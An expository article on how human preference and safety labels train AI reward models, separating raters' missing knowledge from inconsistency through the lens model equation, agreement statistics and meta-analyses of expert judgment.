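# Separating knowledge from consistency in human feedback for AI training

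## How human labels train AI, and two ways a label can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. After its first stage of training, a language model has only learned to predict text, and it will reproduce whatever that text contained, including falsehoods and abuse. Developers therefore pay people to compare or score its outputs. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, later on text summaries, and by 2022 on general assistants.

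The people who judge answers are called raters, and each judgment is called a label. Mistakes in labels have at least two sources. Some raters do not know what makes an answer good or dangerous. Others know but apply their standard inconsistently, so they may pass an answer one day and fail the same answer another day. Psychologists who study expert judgment separate these two sources with a tool called the lens model. Standard training on labels does not separate them, and neither do the usual statistics for checking label quality.

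### From labels to a reward model

A preference label records which of several responses a rater likes better, or how good the rater thinks one response is. A safety label records whether, or how much, a request or response is harmful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected both kinds of label for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors also answered yes-or-no questions about single responses, such as whether one contained violent content or gave harmful advice.

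Training leaves out much of what a rater thinks. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers then reduce to a record of which response the rater preferred. Lambert also points out that the preferred response is only better than the alternatives shown, so both responses may be wrong.

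The reward model turns these comparisons into numbers. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and puts out a score $r(x,y)$. What usually links scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. It is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if $y_1$ scores 1 higher, and 90% if $y_1$ scores 2.2 higher. Training raises the score of the response the rater chose and lowers the score of the other, until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this logistic regression on differences in reward.

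In the last stage the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Raters take no part in this. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for about 33,000 prompts and ran the last stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Whatever pattern the reward model has picked up from the raters, right or wrong, it carries over to answers that no rater has judged. (Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly. Errors in the labels reach it all the same.)

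### One noise term for everything

The formula can be read as describing a rater who perceives each response's true worth plus a random disturbance, and picks whichever response comes out higher. The formula holds exactly if the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls the model "correctly specified" when real preferences fit it. The single disturbance term includes fatigue, slips of the mouse, close calls and disputes about taste. It also includes a false belief if only a few raters hold it, but a false belief that most raters hold becomes part of the score $r$ itself and is counted as quality.

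Researchers who simulate raters often control the noise with a single parameter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) divides the gap between scores by a "temperature". If the temperature doubles, a simulated rater who labeled a given pair correctly 90% of the time does so 75% of the time. However high the temperature, the rater still picks the better response more than half the time.

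Random noise of this sort does relatively little harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation with 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend was the same as with clean labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper's explanation is that the noise averages out, but this takes additional comparisons. Because the simulation covered random error, it is little evidence about raters who consistently favor the wrong answer.

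### Two raters and one wrong label

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. One response states flatly, but falsely, that the two drugs do not interact. The other warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and suggests asking a doctor.

Ana, a rater, has never heard of the interaction, so she judges the answers by how confident they sound. She picks the false one and would pick it every time. Ben knows about the interaction and normally picks the correct answer, but at the end of a long afternoon he skims and picks the false one.

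Either way, the dataset gains the same row, which contains the prompt, the false answer marked as chosen, and the correct answer marked as rejected. Both kinds of rater are plausible. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a long article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, gives an example of fatigue. It follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a rating project on a Sunday evening, afraid that the work would disappear as her last project had, and judged chatbot conversations until she could no longer stay awake.

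Ana and Ben need different remedies. Ana needs to learn about the interaction, have a reference at hand, or pass the question to a pharmacist. Asking her again tomorrow wouldn't help, nor would asking a colleague who shares her belief. A pharmacology lesson wouldn't help Ben, who needs a shorter shift or a second look. A majority vote among several people like him would also usually correct his slip.

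Suppose Ben picks the false answer one time in five. If all the raters are like Ben, 80% of the labels favor the correct answer, and a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$. That gap is too small, but the correct answer still ranks first. If half the raters are like Ana and the rest are like Ben, only 40% of the labels favor the correct answer, and the false one leads by about 0.4. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same people would only make the estimate of that wrong lead more precise. The false answer leads whenever more than three in eight raters are like Ana.

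The 60–40 split alone doesn't show whether it comes from a mixture of Anas and Bens or from raters who all find the choice hard. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related mathematical result, that no finite dataset of pairwise choices alone can show how preferences vary among raters who want different things.

### What agreement statistics measure

Developers often check labels by having two raters judge the same items. Inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which the two give the same label. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

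$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than luck.

In a hypothetical example, three people try to pick the correct answer in each of 100 pairs of medical answers, where one answer is correct and the other is false. The correct answer sounds more confident in 80 pairs, and the false one does in the other 20. The correct answer is on the left in half of each group. Ana always picks the more confident answer, so she gets exactly those 20 wrong. Ben has a one-in-five chance of picking the wrong answer in any pair. Carla, a careful pharmacist, gets everything right. Each of them picks the left answer about half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Ana and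 Carla agree on 80 pairs, which gives a Cohen's kappa of $\kappa = (0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$. Ben and Carla also agree on about 80, so their kappa is about the same.

| Who is compared | Pairs with the same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Carla | 80 | 0.60 |
| Ben and Carla | about 80 | 0.60 |
| Ana and Ben | about 68 | 0.36 |
| Ben and a second rater like Ben | about 68 | 0.36 |
| Ana and a second rater like Ana | 100 | 1.00 |

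Comparing Ana and Ben with Carla does not distinguish them. Ben also agrees with Ana exactly as often as he would with a copy of himself. The perfect score in the last row comes from two people who make the same 20 mistakes, and adding more raters of the same kind cannot fix that error. Showing Ana and Ben the same pairs again on another day would tell them apart. This check is called retest agreement.

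The same doubt applies to real figures. The raters whose labels trained InstructGPT had passed a screening test, and they agreed 72.6% of the time, which would be a kappa of about 0.45 if they chose each side equally often. A separate group, hired without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. If agreement tracked knowledge, the screened group would probably have agreed more often, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

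### What a label can be wrong about

Calling Ana's label wrong assumes a criterion, the thing the label is meant to track. The criterion is easy to identify in the warfarin case, but for many labels it is not, and it depends on the rater's role. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three such roles: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters answer as the designers would if they had the time. A designer who disagrees with a label can overrule it. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they chose raters using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own judgments.

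When raters give evidence, the designers have reason to believe it even if it contradicts their own views. The evidence can be about facts, as in Coyne's example of whether a model has a medication dosage right. It can also be about what a community thinks, such as whether people find certain song lyrics offensive.

Raters with authority settle a question because of who they are. Coyne imagines a representative sample of the public acting as a "mini-legislature" that decides, for example, whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. The developer then has a reason to follow their decision, whether or not that decision matches any prior truth.

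"Missing knowledge" has a clear meaning only where there is a criterion for a correct label. A rater who extends the designers' judgment may not know their policy, a rater who gives evidence about dosages may not know pharmacology, and a rater asked what most people find offensive may misjudge it. But if a rater is asked only whether she herself is offended, her answer works like a reply to a poll, and the more likely fault is a badly drawn sample. When raters have the authority to decide the answer, there is no correct verdict for them to miss, although Coyne requires the verdict to be a reasonable reading of a word like "harmful".

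Consistency is less demanding than knowledge because it doesn't depend on there being a correct answer. A rater who calls the same joke offensive on Monday and harmless on Thursday has applied her standard unevenly, unless she changed her mind. Researchers can therefore measure consistency for almost any label, but they can measure knowledge only after they have named a criterion and found a way to check labels against it.

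Coyne argues that agreement statistics suit extension and factual evidence, because agreement suggests that raters are converging on a real standard. He argues that they do not suit cases where raters represent a population's views or hold authority, since disagreement may then be what needs recording. The second claim seems right, but the first needs a caution, because two raters like Ana would also agree with each other while applying a false standard.

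Knowledgeable, careful raters can still disagree when their instructions are unclear. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne objects that a rater could take this to mean company policy, community standards or the rater's own view. Two raters who choose different standards can disagree even if each knows their standard and applies it consistently. Ouyang and colleagues also changed the priorities during the project. They put helpfulness to the user first for training labels, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations, so a useful reply to a dangerous request could deserve a high mark in training and a low one in evaluation. They stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful" because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the output. Katya had even less information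 in her first project, where she wrote model answers and the standards for judging them. Her managers called the developer only "the client" and never explained what the work was for.

Some pairs of outputs may have no right answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with the method, reports substantial disagreement between raters, especially over similar outputs, even when they understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent.

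### Where human labels still matter in 2026

For some tasks, developers no longer need a person's verdict because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code, and the result serves as the reward. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course that preferences are "what we reach for when there is no right answer". With AI feedback, a language model makes some of these comparisons instead of a person, sometimes by applying a written list of principles, as in Constitutional AI. Coyne cites early studies in which AI feedback did about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, and cost much less.

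People remain in the process. Anthropic uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the training data for its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists preference data but does not specify whether people or models supplied it. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not public.

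Developers now pay for more expertise than they did in 2022. Recruiters offer lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, the company that hired Katya, says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. 凤凰网 explains that no program can test whether a financial analysis or advertising copy is good, so AI companies pay people in those trades to write detailed standards and grade answers against them. Hiring experts addresses errors like Ana's, but it does not by itself prevent errors like Ben's, since Ben already knew the answer.

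## The lens model equation and what studies of expert judgment found

Psychologists faced the problem of Ana and Ben long before anyone trained AI on human labels. They studied physicians, weather forecasters, bank loan officers and others who judge things they cannot observe directly, to learn why some of their judgments were poor. Their main tool was the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. Brunswik, who studied perception, held that people always infer an object's size or distance from cues, such as the image on the retina, rather than perceiving it directly, and that each cue is an imperfect sign of the truth. In drawings of the model, lines fan out from the object to the cues and meet again in the person's judgment, like rays of light passing through a lens.

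### Ten clinicians and 78 patients

Kenneth Hammond extended the model from perception to professional judgment in 1955. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, describes his study. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from records of the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. The cues were four factors scored from the test, and the criterion was the patients' scores on a standard IQ test.

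For each clinician, Hammond computed achievement ($r_a$), the correlation between the 78 estimates and the 78 IQ scores. An achievement of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with IQ, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relation. The median across the ten clinicians was 0.47. (A correlation reflects only how two sets of numbers rise and fall together. A clinician who put every patient 10 points too high would have the same achievement as one who did not.)

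A figure like 0.47 could have several causes. Inkblot responses may reveal little about intelligence, in which case nobody could do much better. The clinicians may have relied on the wrong factors. Or they may have used the right factors inconsistently, so that two patients with nearly identical records got quite different estimates. Hammond could measure how strongly each factor correlated with IQ and with each clinician's estimates, but he had no formula for how much each cause contributed to the shortfall. He and several colleagues developed one in a series of papers in 1964, and the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker wrote the version that became standard.

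### Two regressions on the same cues

Tucker's equation starts from two regressions. A regression finds the weights that make a weighted sum of the cues come as close as possible to some quantity. One regression does this for the criterion, $Y_e$, and the other for the judgments of a single person, $Y_s$. Both use the same cases and the same cues $X_1$ to $X_k$. With every quantity measured from its average, they are:

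$$Y_e = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{e,j} X_j + \varepsilon_e \qquad\qquad Y_s = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s$$

The weights $\beta_{e,j}$ describe how the cues relate to the criterion, and the weights $\beta_{s,j}$ describe the judge's policy. Each regression also yields a prediction for every case, $\hat{Y}_e$ or $\hat{Y}_s$, and a residual, $\varepsilon_e$ or $\varepsilon_s$, which is the part the weighted sum does not reproduce. The equation combines four correlations among these quantities.

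| Term | Correlation between | In Hammond's study, it is high if |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability, $R_e$ | the criterion and its prediction | the four factors together track IQ closely |
| Consistency, $R_s$ | the judgments and their prediction | the clinician sticks to one way of weighting the factors |
| Knowledge, $G$ | the two predictions | the clinician's weighting matches the factors' real relation to IQ |
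| Unmodeled knowledge, $C$ | the two residuals | the clinician picks up signs of IQ that the weighted factors miss |

The derivation is short. Rescale the criterion and the judgments so that each has a variance of 1. Their correlation is then the same as their covariance, and since each is a prediction plus a residual, the covariance has four parts:

$$r_a = \mathrm{cov}(\hat{Y}_e,\hat{Y}_s) + \mathrm{cov}(\hat{Y}_e,\varepsilon_s) + \mathrm{cov}(\varepsilon_e,\hat{Y}_s) + \mathrm{cov}(\varepsilon_e,\varepsilon_s)$$

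The two middle parts are zero. Least-squares regression leaves residuals that have no correlation with any of the cues, and both predictions are just weighted sums of those cues. This is why the two regressions have to use the same ones. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. After the rescaling, the predictions have standard deviations of $R_e$ and $R_s$, and the residuals have standard deviations of $\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$. Substituting these gives the lens model equation:

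$$r_a = R_s R_e\,G + \sqrt{1-R_s^2}\;\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\;C$$

The equation holds for any set of judgments, even if the judge has never thought in terms of weighted sums, so disputes about it are about what its terms mean.

### Reading the terms

Predictability ($R_e$) is a property of the task, not the judge. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) explains the terms with a study in which pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides. The criterion was how many months each patient survived. If the visible features of a slide are only loosely related to survival, $R_e$ is low, and even a judge who weights those features perfectly and consistently cannot achieve more than $R_e$.

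A judge can score 0.8 on knowledge ($G$) despite a fairly serious misunderstanding of the task. Suppose a task has two uncorrelated cues with the same spread, and the first deserves twice the weight of the second. A judge who reverses these weights still has a $G$ of $(2 \times 1 + 1 \times 2)/(\sqrt{5} \times \sqrt{5}) = 0.8$. A judge who uses only the first cue has a $G$ of 0.89, and one who uses only the second has 0.45.

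Consistency is 1 if the judge's own weighted sum reproduces every judgment exactly. Fatigue, haste and wandering attention lower it. Using a steady rule that is not a weighted sum also lowers it, as does changing the weights partway through, for example because the judge is learning.

The last term, $C$, covers what the regressions leave out. It is above zero if the judge uses valid information missing from the researcher's list of cues, or combines the listed cues in a valid way that a weighted sum can't represent. A clinician might notice from the wording of a patient's answers that the patient is unusually bright. If the four factors don't capture this, both regressions will have a positive residual for that patient. $C$ usually adds little to achievement because the two square roots shrink it. With $R_e$ and $R_s$ both at 0.8, the product of the square roots is 0.36, so a $C$ of 0.1 adds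 less than 0.04.

If $C$ is zero, achievement is the product of the other three terms, so even if each is 0.8, achievement is only 0.51.

Ana judged medical answers by how confident they sounded, so her $G$ is low, provided the list of cues includes the medical claims an informed rater would look at. Ben knew the right answer but skimmed, which lowers his $R_s$.

Hammond and David Summers examined this distinction in *Cognitive Control*, a 1972 article in *Psychological Review*. They argued that people may perform poorly because they have weak control over how they use their knowledge, not because they lack it. The arithmetic is simplest when the cues fully determine the criterion, so that $R_e$ is 1 and $r_a = G \times R_s$. One judge with an achievement of 0.6 might then have perfect knowledge ($G = 1$) and a consistency ($R_s$) of 0.6, while another might have perfect consistency and a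 $G$ of 0.6. A lesson on which cues matter would help only the second judge.

### Averages from five decades of studies

Their argument shows that inconsistency could explain poor judgments, but how much it does explain has to be measured. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens model studies from 1954 to 2006. Of about 200 works that looked relevant, 78 reported enough statistics to be included. These covered 259 tasks, with an average of 19 judges per task and 88 judgments per judge, and almost 320,000 judgments in all. Some judges were professionals who forecast hail or predicted how well children would learn to read, but most were novices in a laboratory, often working with artificial cues.

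| Term | Mean | Median | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement, $r_a$ | 0.55 | 0.57 | −0.06 | 1.00 |
| Knowledge, $G$ | 0.81 | 0.91 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| Consistency, $R_s$ | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Predictability, $R_e$ | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Unmodeled knowledge, $C$ | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.11 | 1.00 |

These figures come from a working paper. The final version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), appeared in *Psychological Bulletin* with a somewhat different sample of 249 tasks from 86 papers. It reaches the same main conclusions, that achievement is fairly high on average and that people perform about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones once the noise is accounted for.

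At the mean values, the main part of the equation is $0.81 \times 0.79 \times 0.80 \approx 0.51$. Perfect consistency would raise it to $0.81 \times 0.79 \approx 0.64$, and perfect knowledge would raise it to $0.79 \times 0.80 \approx 0.63$. The losses from inconsistency and imperfect knowledge are therefore practically equal, and they remain so when the $C$ term is included. That term adds about 0.02 to the present figure and to the figure for perfect knowledge, but nothing under perfect consistency, since a perfectly consistent judge leaves no residuals. The totals are then 0.64 for perfect consistency and 0.65 for perfect knowledge.

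A formula that copied the average judge's policy would achieve the same 0.64. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that such formulas do better than the people they copy.

The tie disappears if we use medians instead of means. In half the tasks $G$ was 0.91 or more, but a minority with very low values pulls the mean down to 0.81. The medians multiply to about 0.61. Perfect consistency would raise that to 0.74, and perfect knowledge only to 0.67. In a typical task, then, inconsistency seems to reduce accuracy about twice as much as missing knowledge does.

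Such products are only a rough guide, because a product of means is not the mean of the products. If $G$ and $R_s$ are both 1 in one task and both 0.5 in another, the means multiply to 0.56, but the average of the two products is 0.63. In the real data, tasks with high $G$ also tend to have high $R_s$ (the correlation is 0.42), but this distorts the product of means only slightly. Karelaia and Hogarth report a mean of 0.66 for $G \times R_s$ computed task by task, while the separate means multiply to 0.65. The discrepancy is larger for the medians, whose product of 0.61 is above the actual median achievement of 0.57.

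The kind of task included in the average matters more. Judges had several rounds of practice in 186 of the tasks, usually with some feedback, and both $G$ and $R_s$ tended to be higher in those tasks. In the 67 tasks without practice, the means were 0.70 for $G$, 0.77 for $R_s$ and 0.72 for $R_e$, and their product is 0.39. Perfect consistency would raise the product to 0.50 and perfect knowledge would raise it to 0.55, so imperfect knowledge lowers it more than inconsistency does here. The 2008 figures for tasks of this kind are further apart, at 0.63 for $G$ and 0.80 for $R_s$.

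Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann analyzed only tasks without practice or feedback, 49 in total from 31 studies. Many of the same studies are in both collections, so this is only a partial check. Mean achievement was 0.39, with 0.63 for $G$, 0.77 for $R_s$ and 0.73 for $R_e$. The product of the three terms is 0.35, and perfect knowledge would raise it by twice as much as perfect consistency would. Correcting for measurement error raises $G$ to 0.77 and $R_s$ to 0.85, which narrows the gap but leaves knowledge as the weaker term. The correction is hard to interpret here, however, because it removes effects of the judges' unreliability, which is much of what $R_s$ is supposed to measure.

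A rater who never learns whether her labels were right is in much the same position as these judges, so missing knowledge probably accounts for more of her error than the overall averages suggest.

### More cues, less knowledge

$G$ is clearly lower when judges have more cues. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, $G$ averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more than three, while consistency stayed at about 0.8. Judges with more cues applied their policies about as consistently as other judges, but their policies fitted the task less well.

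Tasks with many cues differ in other ways too. This group included all 48 field studies, and its cues usually overlapped, as a school grade and a test score do. The field setting is probably not the explanation, since $G$ did not differ significantly between laboratory and field studies with more than three cues. Overlap may be part of the explanation, because judges matched the real weights less well when cues overlapped more, even after Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for the number of cues and the predictability of the task.

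Results also differed by whether judges had to find the cues themselves. In most studies the experimenter gave them the cues as a list of values, but in others they had to look at each case and work out what was relevant. Among tasks with more than three cues, judges who worked out the cues themselves had higher knowledge (0.80 against 0.67) and achievement (0.62 against 0.46), but lower consistency (0.75 against 0.83). Their consistency may have been lower because reading a cue from raw material is itself a judgment that can vary from case to case.

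Both $G$ and $R_s$ were lower when a few cues deserved most of the weight. In tasks where each cue outweighs all the lesser ones combined, Karelaia and Hogarth found that $G$ averaged 0.80 and $R_s$ 0.74, compared with 0.91 and 0.81 where all cues deserved equal weight. The warfarin question in Ana and Ben's case also calls for very unequal weights, since one false statement about the drugs should outweigh everything about an answer's length and tone.

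Predictability had almost no relation to either term across the whole collection. In the field studies, though, judges were more consistent on more predictable tasks, with a correlation of 0.52 over 45 tasks. Judgments in noisy areas of real work may therefore lose accuracy in two ways, because the cues predict the truth less well and people use them less consistently.

### What experts have that novices lack

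In the raw averages, experts showed less knowledge than novices, with $G$ at 0.68 in the 27 tasks with experts and 0.83 in the 200 with novices. Much of this gap reflects the tasks that researchers gave them. The experts' tasks were less predictable and had a higher $C$ (0.17, against 0.03 for novices). When Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for both differences, expertise had no significant effect on $G$ or on achievement, but it was associated with higher consistency.

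The same pattern appears in the tasks without feedback that Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann collected. With no adjustment for the task, experts averaged higher than students for consistency (0.83 against 0.71) but lower for knowledge (0.57 against 0.69). Only one of the 31 studies had experts and students judge the same cases, so these averages mostly compare different people doing different tasks.

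Experts may still know more than beginners, because part of their knowledge may be captured by $C$, which the adjustment removes. At the experts' averages, $C$ contributes about 0.06 to an achievement of 0.49, an appreciable share. Most of the experiments also made the task easier for novices by giving everyone the same short list of cues. Beginners therefore did not need to know what to look for, which is a large part of what a pharmacist brings to a question about warfarin. The safer conclusion is that when everyone is given the relevant cues, expertise shows up more dependably as consistency than as better weighting.

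### Differences between tasks

Tasks varied so much that the averages describe few of them well. Knowledge ($G$) varied more than consistency ($R_s$), with standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.14 across Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks. Achievement correlated 0.77 with $G$, 0.52 with $R_s$ and 0.40 with the predictability of the task ($R_e$). Inconsistency lowers achievement in almost every task. Missing knowledge lowers it only a little in most tasks but a great deal in some, and it better predicts which tasks people do badly.

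Professional fields also differ more in knowledge than in consistency. In the uncorrected figures of Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, average consistency was between 0.71 and 0.81 in every field, while average knowledge ranged from 0.38 in psychology to 0.73 in education. The table gives their averages for four groups of experts. Its last two columns show what $G \times R_e \times R_s$ would be if one term were perfect.

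| Experts | $r_a$ | $G$ | $R_s$ | $R_e$ | With perfect consistency | With perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting violence or detecting lies (4 tasks) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Medical judgments (10 tasks) | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Teachers predicting reading scores (2 tasks) | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Weather forecasting (5 tasks) | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

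The top row is the professional counterpart of Ana. Psychologists, psychiatrists, social workers and case managers predicted which patients or prison inmates would become violent, and polygraph interpreters judged who was lying. They applied their policies steadily, and the cues held a good deal of information, but the policies had almost nothing to do with the outcome. Making these judges more consistent would have achieved next to nothing. The forecasters in the bottom row had little left to gain from either remedy, because what held them back was mainly the weather. (Their actual achievement is a little above the figure for perfect consistency, partly because the columns leave out $C$.)

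Each row is based on only a few people. The teachers' figures come from one study of 20 teachers, and most of the forecasting tasks had only two experts each. Results can also vary widely within one profession. The three pathologists who rated Hodgkin's disease had an achievement of almost exactly zero across 193 slides, while nine physicians who assessed the probability of coronary artery disease scored 0.47.

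A very low figure can also mean that the criterion was a poor match for the judgment. The pathologists rated how severe the disease looked, and the researcher compared their ratings with how long the patients lived, which depends on much besides severity. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann give the simpler example of a physician who judges whether cancer is present, when the criterion is whether anyone detected a tumor. Some correct judgments will count as errors, because a cancer can exist before there is a tumor to detect.

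Almost all of these numbers are averages over the judges in a task, since few of the original papers reported individual results. A mean $G$ of 0.8 may come from a group in which everyone has 0.8, or from one in which half the judges understand the task perfectly and the other half have a $G$ of 0.6. In the second group, only the judges with 0.6 would need teaching.

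## Applying the equation to preference and safety labels

No published study seems to have applied the full lens model equation to people's labels of AI outputs. Two papers from late 2026 come close. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) computes every term, but its judges were language models, which classified short messages as human or AI-written and hotel reviews as genuine or fake. For most of the assistant-trained models, $G$ on the messages was between −0.49 and −0.61. These models treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although the human messages had more of both. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 29,347 preference labels from 1,396 people. It has no criterion for response quality, so it can estimate what raters rewarded but not whether those responses were better.

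A shortage of suitable data probably explains much of the gap. Lambert notes that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data. Chen and colleagues used PRISM, a public dataset from 2023 in which people talked with 21 language models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. The participants wrote their own prompts, so PRISM has few if any responses that two people judged or that one person judged twice. It also has no independent check of which responses were factually correct.

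### Finding the cues

To estimate a rater's policy, a researcher needs a list of cues and a measurement of each cue for every response. When the rater chooses between two responses, the regression uses the difference in each cue, such as how many more words one response has.

Chen and colleagues picked twelve features by hand. Length had the largest weight. Among responses to the same prompt, a one standard deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. But hand-picked features can fail to measure what they were chosen to measure. Chen and colleagues counted the numbers and capitalized words in each response as a rough proxy for how factual and informative it was. This count had almost no relation to how factual the raters thought the response was, while length had a modest one.

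Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They turn each pair of responses into embeddings, lists of numbers representing their content, and subtract one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, only about four of which are active for a given pair. A language model describes each feature in words, for example "uses emojis", based on pairs where the feature is strong. A second model applies the description to new pairs, and the researchers drop descriptions that don't match the feature on those pairs. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature changes the chance that raters pick a response, holding the difference in length constant.

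This last step in effect estimates a policy, usually that of all the raters together. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, a refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. By contrast, raters in HH-RLHF, an older dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, marked down responses that went along with violent or illegal requests. Across datasets, the features achieved about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, so they leave out much that affects choices.

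The method can only find cues that vary among the responses. PRISM's responses come from many models and differ in tone and in whether they refuse. In another dataset, Community Alignment, a single model wrote all the candidates, with instructions to express diverse values. Those candidates differ more in topic, such as whether they discuss environmental issues, and less in style. Their layout still varied enough to show that writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 percentage points.

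Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions, because correctness may be the main influence on those choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. This makes sense for a study of taste, but it removes correctness, the cue that matters most for Ana.

The earlier example of 100 pairs of medical answers, where Ana's reliance on confidence made her right on 80 and Carla, the pharmacist, was always right, shows what happens without that cue. Suppose a researcher records confidence as the only cue. Ana then gets a $G$ of 1 and an $R_s$ of 1, and the equation attributes her errors to a predictability of only 0.6. Carla also gets a $G$ of 1, but her $R_s$ is 0.6, because confidence explains her choices poorly. Everything else she knows ends up in the leftover term:

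$$r_a = 1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1$$

Someone who looked only at $G$ and $R_s$ would keep Ana and send Carla for retraining. So for factual questions, the cues have to include the claims themselves, and someone who knows the subject has to code them.

### A second rater in place of the criterion

Many labels have no criterion, or none that anyone has recorded. The algebra still works if a second rater takes the criterion's place. Regress both raters' judgments on the same cues, and their correlation splits in the same way:

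$$r_{12} = G_{12}\,R_1 R_2 + C_{12}\sqrt{1-R_1^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_2^2}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two raters' consistencies. $G_{12}$ is the correlation between their modeled policies. $C_{12}$ is above zero if both raters respond to something outside the list of cues, such as a wrong dosage that the researcher did not code.

Hammond proposed comparing people this way in 1965 to study conflicts that come from how the parties think about a problem rather than what they want. If $C_{12}$ is zero and two raters have identical policies ($G_{12} = 1$) and a consistency of 0.8 each, their ratings correlate at only $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. A manager who saw that figure might rewrite the guidelines, although the raters already agree on what the guidelines mean. Two perfectly consistent raters whose policies correlate at 0.64 would produce the same figure, and discussing the guidelines might help them.

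Discussion can make people's judgments less consistent. In laboratory experiments from around 1970, Berndt Brehmer trained pairs of people to use different policies and then had them make joint judgments. Their policies moved closer together, but they went on disagreeing about as much as before because they became less consistent, dropping their old policies faster than they learned to apply new ones. A meeting to align raters could likewise raise $G_{12}$ without changing their agreement at first.

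What $G_{12}$ means depends on who the second rater is. If the second rater is a designer, which suits the case Coyne calls extension, $G_{12}$ measures how well the first rater has learned the designer's policy. If the second rater is a verified expert, $G_{12}$ approximates the first rater's knowledge. If both raters are like Ana, $G_{12}$ is 1 and both are wrong on the same items. Where raters hold authority, $G_{12}$ only measures how alike they are.

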